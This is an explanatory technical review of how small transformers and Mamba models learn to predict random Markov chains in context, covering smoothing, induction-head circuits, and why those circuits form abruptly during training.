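The 2022 in-context learning score shows that a language model's predictions improve by about 0.4 nats between two points in a text. Researchers can't calculate the best possible prediction for ordinary text, so they don't know how much better the model could have done. For random Markov chains, the best prediction is known at every position, so they can measure how far a model falls short of it. They can also calculate in advance how much a change in the training data should affect its predictions.

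Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested such a prediction with biased coins. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins that came up 1 with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any probability from 0 to 1. They then tested both models on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's (a bit is 0.69 nats). The ideal predictors for the two cases differ by 2.290 bits. The models had therefore learned to weigh the counts as well as collect them. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention gathers the counts and the MLPs learn the weighing.

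They also measured when looking at what followed a token earlier improves prediction. They used chains with 64 states in which every row of the matrix is a distorted version of one shared set of frequencies. With no distortion, all the rows are the same, and the order of the tokens contains no useful information. They trained one model on normal sequences and another on shuffled ones, which have the same token counts but no meaningful order. The difference between the two models' losses on normal sequences measures how much token order helps prediction.

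With no distortion, using the order made predictions slightly worse for both the transformer and the ideal predictor. At a fairly high level of distortion, using the order improved predictions after 64 tokens by 0.263 bits per token for the transformer and 0.262 for the ideal predictor, each with a standard error of about 0.03. By 1,024 tokens, the transformer's improvement had grown to 0.91 bits. Copying from earlier cases therefore became useful to the model about when the theory predicted.

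However, a model can match the best predictor without an induction head. Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention. A single-layer Mamba matched the smoothed estimate more closely than a two-layer transformer did, while a one-layer transformer failed. Mamba could not learn the task without its convolution, which combines each token with the few before it and so plays a role similar to that of a previous-token head. Good predictions are therefore evidence that a model estimates transition probabilities, but identifying the circuit requires looking inside the model.

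### What the setting leaves out

The add-one formula would work very poorly for language. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and one token has occurred ten times in a document, followed by the same token each time. The formula would give that successor a probability of 11/50,267, or 0.02%. Its flat prior treats all successors as equally plausible at the outset, but in real text most words have relatively few likely successors. The general principle of combining counts with expectations learned in training might still carry over to language.

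Those expectations can also make predictions worse on other kinds of chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on chains with 30 states and α = 0.1, so each state had only a few likely successors. The models predicted new chains of the same kind very well, but their errors grew considerably on chains with more evenly spread transitions. Giving each state a new random vector in every sequence reduced those errors, but it required larger models and made predictions slightly worse on familiar chains.

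Making the rows independent is another simplification. In Edelman and colleagues' task, what followed b reveals almost nothing about what will follow a, so when a state appears for the first time, the model has almost no evidence for predicting what comes next. In a document, the words that follow one name can be a good guide to what will follow another. Feder and Urbanke's chains with shared frequencies capture a little of this. On tokens that had appeared for the first time, their eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of the ideal predictor in every test. With strongly distorted rows, a predictor that used only overall token counts fell 0.211 bits short after 64 tokens, compared with 0.012 for the transformer. The models were therefore using evidence from other states, which the simple matching circuit ignores.

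Language models also start with much more specific knowledge than models trained on random chains. A language model has learned that "San" often precedes "Francisco", and it has to combine that knowledge with the contents of the document. Feder and Urbanke expect their account to fail when training data does not consist of fresh examples from a stable family of sources. They still predict, among other things, that a language model should adapt slowly when the source of a text changes partway through. Their experiments cover only artificial sequences and models with up to 26 million parameters, so these predictions remain untested.

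## Does the circuit only count exact matches?

Counting works only if the current context has occurred before, and long contexts rarely recur. An order-2 chain with five tokens has 25 possible contexts. In a 32-token sequence, 30 tokens follow a full context, so each context occurs 1.2 times on average and many never occur. At order 5 there are 3,125 possible contexts, and almost every context in the sequence is new when it appears. A predictor that counts only exact matches then has no matches to count, or it has a single match and gives every other token a probability of zero.

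Earlier constructions of the circuit, such as the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, make exact matches score so far above everything else that they get all the attention. D'Angelo and colleagues worked out that when the scores are moderate, the head also counts partial matches, in which only some of the preceding tokens agree. Those tokens must still be identical, not just similar in meaning.

### Two classical remedies

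N-gram models had the same shortage of data. Adding a constant α, called a pseudo-count, to every count avoids zero probabilities (the add-one formula uses α = 1), but it gives all unseen continuations of a context the same probability. If "near San" is new, every token gets the same probability after it, even if "Francisco" has followed "San" everywhere else in the text.

Jelinek–Mercer interpolation uses the shorter contexts as well. For order 2, it predicts

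λ₂ × (frequency after the last two tokens) + λ₁ × (frequency after the last token) + λ₀ × (overall frequency),

where the three weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a token that has never followed the last two tokens, but follows the last one half the time and makes up 5% of the text, gets 0 + 0.15 + 0.005 = 0.155. The weights are usually tuned on separate data and then stay the same for every prediction. A related method, Katz back-off, uses the longest context that has occurred and turns to a shorter one only when it has to.

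### Counting partial matches

D'Angelo and colleagues start from the two-layer circuit that uses one first-layer head for each of the k preceding tokens. When the second-layer head compares the current context with an earlier one, it adds β₁ to the score if the most recent tokens agree, β₂ if the ones before them agree, and so on. They prove that suitable weights make the circuit give token m the probability

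P(m) = [e^κ / V + Σ_M e^β(M) × N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ_M e^β(M) × N_M].

The symbols mean the following:

- **V** is the number of different tokens.
- **M** is a pattern of agreement, such as "the most recent tokens agree but the older ones do not". The sum runs over all 2^k patterns.
- **N_M(m)** is the number of positions that have exactly this pattern and contain the token m. **N_M** is the total for all tokens.
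- **β(M)** is the sum of the β values for the tokens that agree.
- **κ** is the score of a special token at the start of the sequence. Without a start token, e^κ is replaced by 0.

Scores add up, but softmax raises e to each score, so the weights multiply. Suppose that the text now reads "in San", and that β₁ and β₂ are both 2. Four earlier passages would count as follows:

| Earlier passage | Tokens that agree | Score | Weight | Share of attention |
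|---|---|---|---|---|
| in San **Antonio** | both | 4 | 54.6 | 78% |
| near San **Francisco** | "San" | 2 | 7.4 | 10% |
| in Los **Angeles** | "in" | 2 | 7.4 | 10% |
| went to **the** | none | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Each missing token divides a passage's weight by e², or about 7.4. The attention head can also use matches with gaps. Jelinek–Mercer interpolation would not single out "in Los", because it shortens a context by dropping the oldest token first.

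The effect of the weights is easiest to see at order 1. In the prompt a b a b b a from the previous section, the current token is a. Five positions have a token before them:

| Position | Token before it | Token | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | yes |
| 3 | b | a | no |
| 4 | a | b | yes |
| 5 | b | b | no |
| 6 | b | a | no |

With no start token and β = 0, matches and mismatches have equal weight, so the probability of b is 3/5, its share of the five positions. If a match weighs four times as much as a mismatch, the probability is (4 + 4 + 1) / (4 + 4 + 3) = 9/11. As β grows without limit, only the two matches count, and the probability approaches 1.

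The middle case interpolates between the overall frequency of b (3/5), with a weight of 5/11, and its frequency after a (1), with a weight of 6/11, which gives 9/11. Unlike the fixed weights of Jelinek–Mercer, these depend on the prompt. With one match among the five positions, the frequency after a would get a weight of only 3/8, and with no match it would get none. The head therefore backs off to shorter contexts without a separate rule.

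In a long prompt, a match loses some attention to other positions. That attention is noise for copying, but it helps with estimating probabilities because it supplies the overall token frequencies as a fallback.

### Pseudo-counts from the start token

Soft matching is still an average, so it doesn't reflect how many matches there are. If every count in the example were 100 times larger, b would still get 9/11. For the prediction to reflect the additional evidence in a longer prompt, β has to increase with the prompt's length.

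D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate ratio between the weights of a match and a mismatch by requiring the partial matches to contribute α pseudo-counts per token on average. At order 1, the ratio should be about 1 + (T − 2)/(αV), where T is the length of the prompt. In the example, T = 6, V = 2 and α = 1, so the ratio is 3. The probability of b is then 7/9, or 0.78, close to the best prediction of 3/4.

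The start token provides pseudo-counts more directly. In the construction, its vector has the entry 1/V for every token, so attending to it promotes all tokens equally. Its score does not depend on the rest of the prompt. If its weight e^κ is αV times the weight of a full match, it acts like α extra matches for each token. As β grows, the partial matches drop out and the prediction becomes

(count of m after the current context + α) / (count of the context + αV).

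In the example, the start token counts as one extra match followed by a and one followed by b. The probability of b is then (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4, which is the best prediction. These pseudo-counts stay fixed while the real counts grow, so nothing has to be adjusted for prompt length.

A start token in a language model need not promote every token equally. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, attending to it had almost no effect on the output. That may work better for a language model, since other components can then use patterns learned in training to promote likely continuations.

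### What trained transformers do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on order-2 chains with five tokens, using three kinds of two-layer model:

- the construction, with its weights set by hand apart from the β values in some tests
- a trained model with the same simplified architecture, which has no MLPs and stores each layer's output next to its input instead of adding the two
- a standard transformer with MLPs, layer normalisation and vectors of 64 numbers.

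Training lasted a million steps, with 32 sequences per step, and the loss included only the prediction after the last token. The researchers then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true transition probabilities and the model's predictions. They plot the results as curves without listing the values.

In the first set of chains, the probabilities after each pair of tokens were drawn independently from a flat distribution, so adding one to each count is optimal. Without a start token, the construction with β = 100 behaved like exact counting and made large errors on short sequences. Setting β by the approximate formula brought it close to the optimum. With that β, a full match weighs about 23 times as much as no match in a 32-token sequence, and about 7,200 times as much in a 1,024-token one. The trained model also spread its attention over partial matches and came close to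 the optimum.

When the rows are independent, one context gives no information about another, so the tokens that follow many partially matching contexts average out to a roughly even distribution. Partial matches help because the pseudo-counts should have this distribution. A start token is a cleaner source of pseudo-counts, and when there was one, the trained model attended to it and to exact matches instead of partial matches.

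The second set of chains used a hierarchical prior, in which related contexts have similar continuations. The researchers first drew a base distribution over the five tokens, then a distribution for each single token centred on the base, and finally one for each pair centred on the distribution for its more recent token. Each step used a concentration of 5. If the distribution for the shorter context were known, the best prediction would therefore add five pseudo-counts in proportion to it. Add-one smoothing also adds five, but spreads them evenly over the tokens. Suppose a pair is new, and "b" follows its more recent token 60% of the time. Add-one smoothing gives "b" a probability of 0.2, while the better rule gives it 0.6.

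All three kinds of model performed about equally well on these chains, and substantially better than add-α smoothing with any fixed α tested. The construction had only two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂, so soft matching is enough to explain the trained models' performance. Even with a start token available, the models kept attending to partial matches, which were informative on these chains. The same architecture largely ignored partial matches on the independent chains, where they were uninformative, which is good evidence that training adjusts the circuit to the data.

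The learned weights also favoured agreement on the more recent token over agreement on the older one (β₁ > β₂). D'Angelo and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the structure of the prior, in which two pairs that share their more recent token have distributions centred on the same parent, while pairs that share only the older token generally do not. They have not proved that the learned values are optimal.

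The standard transformer's attention patterns closely matched the theory. One first-layer head copied the previous token, another copied the token before that, and the second layer attended most to full matches and less to partial ones. This evidence has some gaps. The researchers did not ablate any heads. In the simplified model trained without a start token, the first-layer heads began training as copying heads, so that model shows only that training keeps the first half of the circuit and finds the second. For the hierarchical chains, they trained models separately at nine sequence lengths, so each could settle on β values suited to one length, whereas a language model has to predict at every position of a text.

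The comparison on hierarchical chains is also less demanding than it sounds, because add-α smoothing ignores the structure in the prior. The best possible prediction has no simple formula there, and the researchers did not calculate it, so it is unknown how far the model falls short of it. Feder and Urbanke did calculate the optimum for a different kind of shared structure, their order-1 chains with 64 tokens and one shared set of frequencies. Their eight-layer transformers came within 0.007 bits of it at every tested position up to 64 tokens. Two-layer models, which had less training, did worse. The larger models must do more than soft matching on these chains, because after a token with no earlier match they predicted better than overall token frequencies allow.

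D'Angelo and colleagues also explain why the circuit in these experiments checks only whether tokens are identical. In random Markov chains the labels are interchangeable, since swapping every a with every b gives an equally likely sequence. They prove that if the simplified model's initial weights treat all labels alike, idealised training preserves this symmetry. When the first layer copies tokens, the second layer can then learn to check only whether two tokens are the same, though it could in principle compare tokens at different distances. Words are not interchangeable in this way, so the result gives no reason to expect exact matching in language models, where some heads match rhymes or translations.

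### When the useful context varies in length

In a fixed-order chain, the next token always depends on the same number of previous tokens. In a variable-order chain, it might depend on only the last token when that token is b or c, but on the last two when the last is a. An order-2 counter then needlessly splits the data after b into three groups, and an order-1 counter merges cases after a that it should keep separate. The predictor has to determine from the prompt which contexts to extend.

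In *Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context*, Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024) trained transformers on chains of this kind with three tokens, a maximum order of 5 and sequences of 1,536 tokens. The best predictor for their training distribution is context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. It weights every possible choice of which contexts to extend by how well that choice fits the sequence so far.

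One-layer transformers did only slightly better than predicting from overall token frequencies. Transformers with two or more layers and eight heads per layer followed the optimum fairly closely over the whole sequence. Extra layers brought small gains, which levelled off at about four layers. These transformers also beat Kneser–Ney smoothing, a classical method that blends in shorter contexts but relies mostly on the longest one. Attention-only models did considerably worse than full transformers, although Edelman and colleagues showed that they can handle fixed-order chains.

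Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal prediction is a weighted average of the smoothed estimates for every context length from 0 to the maximum. This has the same form as Jelinek–Mercer interpolation, but the weights depend on whether longer contexts have predicted different continuations. In the soft-matching formula, the weights depend only on how many earlier contexts match and how fully, not on what followed them, so it favours a longer match even when the extra token has proved irrelevant.

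Calculating the better weights requires counts, but an attention head's average preserves only proportions. Zhou and colleagues show how a transformer could recover the counts by also measuring which tokens came *before* each context. Suppose 40% of the tokens in a 100-token prompt are "a", and "c" came before a quarter of them. Then "c a" has occurred 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 times. Attention can collect the proportions but can't multiply them, so in this construction the MLP does the multiplication. This could explain why attention-only models performed poorly.

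The full construction copies recent tokens in one layer, collects statistics in the next, and then uses one layer for each step from the longest context to the shortest. For a maximum order of 5, it has seven layers, but trained models came close to the optimum with two. To find out how, Zhou and colleagues built the first two attention layers by hand, trained only the MLP and output layer after them, and varied the information given to the MLP. Performance fell as they removed information about counts. Replacing the backward statistics with the true counts made almost no difference, and ordinary two-layer transformers did about as well as both versions. An MLP can therefore approximate the right weights in one step. Akyürek and colleagues compared their transformers with a learned reweighting of n-grams that has a similar form.

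However, the differences between the versions were small, and similar losses do not prove that the trained models work the same way. Their attention patterns fit the account. Some early heads copy recent tokens, and later ones attend to places where the last three tokens matched.

### Smoothing without attention

Mamba, the architecture with a running summary that Bondaschi and colleagues studied, reaches the smoothed estimate by another route. They prove that a simplified one-layer version can reproduce add-α smoothing exactly for order-1 chains with any number of states. It keeps a table of transition counts and updates it after every token. For a b a b b a, the table would read:

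| | Followed by a | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 |

The current token, a, selects the first row. Adding one to each entry gives 1 and 3, and dividing 3 by their sum gives b a probability of 3/4. Mamba adds up transitions instead of averaging over them, so it keeps the totals and needs neither partial matches nor a start token.

The trained models' internal values matched this construction. The factor that controls how much of the old summary survives each step stayed close to 1, so the model kept almost all of it. Transitions from other tokens contributed almost nothing to the prediction. When Bondaschi and colleagues inserted a special token after which the transition probabilities changed, the factor dropped to 0 at that token, which erased the summary.

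The model needs the convolution because it has to see both tokens of a transition at once to record it. In the experiments, learning a chain of order k required a convolution that covered at least k + 1 tokens. On ordinary text, adding convolution to models with about 14.5 million parameters lowered Mamba's perplexity from 30.68 to 27.55 and a transformer's from 29.28 to 28.67, though the benefit seemed to shrink in deeper models.

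A table of counts needs much more memory at higher orders. For order-k chains with two tokens, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that any model that relies on a fixed-size running summary, however many layers it has, needs memory that grows at least in proportion to 2^k to stay close to the add-one estimate. A transformer avoids this requirement by keeping information about every earlier position and searching it when a context recurs, so its memory grows with the length of the prompt instead.

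## Why do induction heads form abruptly in training?

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes each weight slightly at every step to lower the loss. Yet induction heads form within a short stretch of training, after a long period without them, both in language models and in small models trained on Markov chains.

Accuracy scores can make a gradual change look sudden, because a token that climbs from last place to second among 50,257 candidates still counts as wrong. Aoyama and colleagues therefore tracked four measures while training a model with 125 million parameters: accuracy on repeated random tokens, the average rank of the correct token, and the best head's scores for prefix matching and copying. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other three, but all four changed abruptly at about the same time.

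### Each head needs the other

A previous-token head writes records that are useless for induction until a later head reads them, and an induction head has nothing to match until those records exist. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reduced this dependence to a formula. The prompt contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then a new item that belongs with one of the eight. Write δ for how strongly the first layer favours the previous token, and β for how strongly the second layer favours a match. The share of attention that reaches the correct label is roughly

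e^y / (e^y + 16), where y = β × e^δ / (e^δ + 8).

These are the shares for some illustrative values:

| δ (previous token) | β (matching) | Attention on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% |

Improving the first layer alone has no effect on the loss, and improving the second alone has little. Gradient descent therefore changes both layers only slightly early in training.

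Reddy's formula for the loss adds a third quantity, c, which measures how well the final classifier reads the label that attention delivers. δ affects the output only through y, and y only through the attention that c multiplies, so when all three start at zero, only c can have a gradient. Reddy's network chose among 32 labels, eight of which appeared in the prompt. Attention spread evenly over the prompt delivers a blend of those eight, so the classifier can learn to prefer them to the 24 absent ones. As c grows, δ and β matter more, until the loss drops steeply and the model learns both quickly.

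The full network, which has two attention layers with one head each, behaved the same way. Its accuracy on new items rose slowly as it learned to guess among the labels in the prompt, then jumped. To remove the slow phase, Reddy used only eight labels and included all of them in every prompt, so guessing among them gave no advantage. Only two of six runs then learned the task, and the other four settled on a worse solution. However, six runs is a small sample, and the change also altered the task.

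In experiments on Markov chains, Edelman and colleagues found nearly the opposite of Reddy's result: data that rewarded a simpler strategy delayed the induction head. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on which part of the circuit the simpler strategy trains. In Reddy's task, it trains the classifier that the induction head later uses, whereas on Markov chains it trains the model to spread attention evenly, which further training has to undo to form a selective head.

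### Training with parts of the circuit already in place

Singh and colleagues tested which parts depend on each other by supplying some of them from the start. Their starting point was a toy model in which training has to learn several factors of a product. With three single numbers p, q and r, and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − pqr)², and gradient descent changes p at the rate

(1 − pqr) × qr.

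If p, q and r all start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01 at first. Each number reaches 0.5 after about 8.1 units of training time. By then, the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.38. Over the next 1.4 units, each number reaches 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.04. If q and r are held at 1, p approaches its target smoothly and the plateau disappears. A smooth curve therefore suggests that a single part is being learned.

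The researchers applied this idea to a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each prompt showed two images with randomly assigned labels, then a third image of the same class as one of them. The model learned to guess between the two labels, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% before rising abruptly to 99.99%. In further runs, using a version of the model with one active head in the second layer, they *clamped* some of its internal activations, fixing them throughout training at the values a finished circuit would produce.

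| Supplied from the start | How the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole output | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| The first layer's output and copying | Close to smooth |
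| The first layer's output and matching | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: copying the previous token in the first layer, matching queries to keys, and copying the matched label to the output. Researchers had often assumed the last was easy to learn. Supplying only attention to the previous token, a common sign that an induction head is about to form, made little difference.

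The division into parts also explains some effects of the data. Adding image classes delayed the abrupt change by slowing the matching part. Adding labels also delayed it, but by slowing the copying part, and Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way.

Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but the abrupt change came sooner when all eight trained together. By the end of training, the heads were partly redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and keeping only that head still gave 98% accuracy.

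### Weight matrices as memories

*Birth of a Transformer* tracks how the circuit forms, one weight matrix at a time. Its training sequences imitate the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that certain trigger characters are always followed by the same output character within a sequence. For example, "a" might always precede "b" in one sequence and "s" in another. The model can learn the ordinary letter pairs in its weights but has to take the trigger pairs from the prompt. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the outputs with over 99% accuracy after each trigger pair's first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

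The model forms the circuit because of the triggers. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) points out that sequences drawn only from bigram probabilities often lack consistent repeated patterns, which prevents an induction head from emerging. This applies when all sequences share the same probabilities, which is not the case for the sequences used by Edelman and colleagues.

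*Birth of a Transformer* treats each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of matrices v uᵀ, one for each stored pair of vectors (u, v). If the input vectors u have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, multiplying the weight matrix by one of them returns approximately the v paired with it. Random vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles when they have many entries. With 256 entries, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 0.06 in size.

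An induction head needs three such memories:

- The first layer's key matrix pairs each position with the one before it.
- The second layer's key matrix pairs each token with the record of that token left by the first layer.
- The second layer's output matrix pairs the copied token with its own entry in the output vocabulary.

Gradient descent builds these memories because each update adds pairs in proportion to the model's prediction errors. If the model gives "b" too little probability after some input, the update strengthens the pairing between that input and "b".

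The model learned the ordinary letter pairs first, then learned the parts of the induction head in order from the output back toward the input. The output memory can start to form while attention is still spread evenly, because the token that follows a trigger recurs in the sequence and so makes up more of the average than usual. Once the model can use a copied token, attending to the right position lowers the loss further, so training can then improve the key matrices. Reddy's network likewise learned to read labels before it learned to find the right one.

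The researchers froze the token vectors and several other matrices at random values, which let them prove that a few gradient steps, taken from the top layer down, recover the required memories. The result explains the order of learning better than it explains the length of the plateau.

### Why simpler solutions hold training back

Proofs about training need strong simplifications, and some of these remove the plateau. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) compares several earlier analyses. Edelman and colleagues' theory covers a single gradient step on order-1 Markov chains with two states. Nichani and colleagues (2024) studied how gradient descent forms induction heads while learning a more general causal structure, in which a token may depend, for example, on the tokens two and four positions back. Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed n-gram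 data using a model with a feedforward layer that selects the relevant tokens. But they trained it in three prescribed stages and started different heads on different tokens, so their model did not have to pass through the usual sequence of simpler solutions.

Varre and colleagues show that the gradient nearly vanishes at the simpler solutions, where a model predicts as well as possible from too few preceding tokens. In the earlier two-state chain, the next state is A with probability 0.9 after an A and 0.5 after a B. A model that uses only state frequencies always gives A a probability of 0.833. This is 0.067 too low after an A and 0.333 too high after a B, but A occurs five times as often, so the errors cancel on average.

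To improve, the model would have to raise the probability it predicts after A and lower it after B. If every small change to its weights affects both cases equally, no small change lowers the loss, so the gradient is zero. In general, the gradient is zero if the model predicts the correct probabilities given only the last few tokens, and small weight changes affect its predictions only through those tokens.

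The proof covers n-grams of any length and vocabularies of any size, and it applies to each shorter n-gram predictor. It assumes a two-layer model that has no MLPs and whose first-layer attention depends only on position. The gradient at these shorter predictors reaches zero only in the limit, as the sequences and the weights grow without bound. In an experiment on 4-gram data, the loss plateaued close to the losses of the shorter n-gram predictors.

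A near-zero gradient explains why training slows at these solutions. The theorem does not prove that training will reach them or show how it leaves them.

### How training escapes the plateau

Gibson and colleagues study this escape in models that see a new Markov chain in every training sequence. Because no state is special in such data, they could replace large attention matrices with single numbers. Two of these numbers, the same δ and β as in Reddy's formula, dominated training. Both start at zero, and while they stay there, attention is spread evenly and the model predicts from state frequencies.

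A rough calculation suggests that the loss falls only in proportion to the product βδ. If so, both gradients would be zero when β and δ are zero, and making both numbers negative would reduce the loss as much as making both positive. Gibson and colleagues found that this calculation leaves out two weak statistical biases, each of which pushes one of the numbers slightly in the right direction.

The push on δ comes from states that recur after two steps. With ten states and randomly drawn transition matrices, a state reappears two steps later with an average probability of 0.108, compared with 0.1 by chance. Predicting a repeat of the previous state is therefore slightly better than predicting from overall frequencies. One path in the model, which the finished induction head does not use, carries the first layer's output straight to the prediction, so attending to the previous state helps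 a little even before the model does any matching.

The push on β comes from the first layer's even averaging over the text so far. Suppose the current state is A and B often follows A. At each earlier B, the average contains slightly more A than usual, because an A often came just before. If the second layer matches the current A against these averages, it attends a little more to the Bs, and B is likely to come next. The effect at position i is proportional to 1/i, because one extra A counts for less in a longer average. Summed over N positions, the effect grows like log N.

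Near the plateau, the two numbers grow at approximately these rates:

dβ/dt = I × H_N / (3N) and dδ/dt = F / (3N).

H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, I is a positive constant that depends on how the matrices are drawn, and F is about 0.08 for the ten-state chains. Since β grows faster, it determines the waiting time, which is proportional to N / log N. Lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait about 3.2 times as long. If the model trains on predictions at every position instead of only the last, the wait grows like N / (log N)², so the same lengthening should make it about 2.6 times as long. Once both numbers are near 1, the exponentials in softmax amplify any further change, and the loss drops sharply.

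The same rates fit Varre and colleagues' result. Both pushes shrink towards zero as sequences get longer, so the plateau would have no slope in the limit of infinite length.

To test the explanation, Gibson and colleagues removed one bias by generating each sequence as usual and then redrawing its second-to-last state. This destroyed the link between the states on either side of the final one. The theory predicts that β should still grow in proportion to training time t, while δ, which now depends on β growing first, should grow like t² instead of t. Both predictions held in the simplified model. The waiting time also followed the predicted formula, both in that model and in a less simplified two-layer transformer trained by plain gradient descent with momentum.

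The formula fails under conditions closer to those of language models. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small but consistent gradient changes a weight about as fast as a large one. With AdamW and training at every position, the waiting time hardly changed with sequence length. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position embeddings, which build position into the comparison of queries and keys. Even under plain gradient descent, the growth of β and δ deviated from the simple laws when the attention weights started very small.

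### Which texts produce induction heads

In the theories above, induction always helps predict the training data. In natural text, it helps only when pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues varied this repetition in several ways. They first trained models on web text, changing the proportion of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads develop faster once they had begun to form and made them stronger by the end of training, but had no clear effect on when they began to form. No induction heads formed at the lowest proportion, 30%, or when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for repeats.

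They then generated sequences from the bigram statistics of web text and controlled two quantities in the second half of each one:

- **Frequency** is how often a token recurs after an earlier pair, as the second A does in "A B ... A".
- **Reliability** is how often B then follows again.

Across 60 two-layer models, both had to be high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed. With the two values swapped they did not, although both settings give the same number of repeated pairs. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

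reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |

A model therefore gains more from a few reliable repetitions than from many unreliable ones, presumably because a copying rule that usually fails barely lowers the loss. The formula describes models with a context of 64 tokens, and the exact values might change with longer contexts.

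Repetition alone was not enough. In fully artificial data where each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats, no head scored well on prefix matching even at the highest frequency and reliability, though some other measures showed partial induction. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when two conditions both held: the tokens fell into categories with similar successors, and a few tokens were very common while most were rare, as words are in natural language.

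Longer contexts can speed up or slow down the formation of induction heads, depending on the task. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), models had to look up the partner of a given token in a list of pairs. The plateau grew in proportion to the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. Aoyama and colleagues found that in natural text, longer contexts reduced the number of updates before induction heads began to form. They suggest that longer passages supply more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and that this outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right pair.

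### How much of this applies to language models?

The dependence between parts of the circuit is the explanation most likely to apply to other models, because it arises in any model that builds an induction head from two layers. The 2022 smeared-key experiment is also consistent with it, because smeared keys provide much of what the first layer would otherwise have to compute. Providing this in the clamping experiments shortened the abrupt change but did not remove it, and Olsson and colleagues also still saw an abrupt change in models with smeared keys.

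Evidence from a larger model also supports the role of repetition. When Şahin and colleagues stopped rewarding a billion-parameter language model for completing repeated pairs during training, it formed far fewer strong induction heads. By contrast, the evidence for the boundary between frequency and reliability comes from small models and partly artificial text.

Plateaus are harder to compare. A model trained on random Markov chains has little else to learn before induction heads form, so its loss stays flat. A language model's loss keeps falling, with only a small bump when induction heads appear, because the model is also learning grammar, spelling and facts. The part of its loss that depends on copying might still be flat beforehand, but the overall curve would not show it.

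The escape theory's timing law does not transfer to language models. It predicts that longer sequences delay induction heads, but Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates needed to form them fell with context length, scaling as context length to the power −0.62. The theory holds the statistics of the source fixed, whereas longer passages of natural text contain more repetition. Common optimisers also weaken the predicted effect.

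The theory's more general idea, that training has to pick up a weak signal, is easier to reconcile with language models. Larger batches average out more noise, and in Aoyama and colleagues' fit, doubling the batch size cut the number of updates needed by about 23%. But larger batches would help with many kinds of learning, so this is weak evidence for the two biases Gibson and colleagues identified.

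## When does a transformer recognise a known process instead of counting?

In most of the Markov chain experiments described so far, every training sequence came from a new transition matrix, so storing matrices in the weights helped little. If the sequences are instead newly sampled from a fixed set of K chains, a model can identify which chain produced the prompt and recall that chain's transition matrix from its weights instead of counting.

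Suppose training used two chains equally often. Both move from B to A half the time, but after an A the first chain repeats A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. The prompt is A A A. The first chain produces these two transitions with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and the second with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the first is the source with probability 0.81/0.85, or about 95%. Averaging the chains' predictions with weights of about 95% and 5% gives another A a probability of 0.87. Add-one counting gives 0.75, which is further from the first chain's 0.9.

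On a new chain, recognition can fail no matter how long the prompt is. Suppose A follows A half the time. Counting gives an estimate that approaches the correct 0.5 as the prompt grows, but recognition predicts 0.2, because the second chain, though a poor fit, still fits better than the first.

Counting and recognition are the same Bayesian calculation with different priors. The prior for counting covers all possible transition matrices, while the prior for recognition covers only K particular ones. Gibson and colleagues compared ideal versions of the two on sequences from 128 known chains with ten states each. Recognition came close to its best loss after about 100 observed states, while counting needed about 10,000 to do comparably well. Recognition has to pick one chain out of 128, which takes seven bits of information, whereas counting has to estimate 90 separate probabilities.

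### Four strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 chains. They found four strategies, because a model can either count or recognise, and can do either from state frequencies or from transitions. For the prompt A A A and the two chains above, the strategies give another A these probabilities (with one added to each count):

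| | From state frequencies | From transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Recognition | 0.84 | 0.87 |

A model that recognises chains from state frequencies compares how often each state appears in the prompt with each chain's long-run frequencies. The first chain spends 83% of its time in A and the second 38%, so a run of As favours the first. The model then predicts from the recalled chain's full transition matrix. This strategy cannot distinguish two chains with the same long-run frequencies, and with 128 chains it needs about 1,000 states, ten times as many as recognition from transitions.

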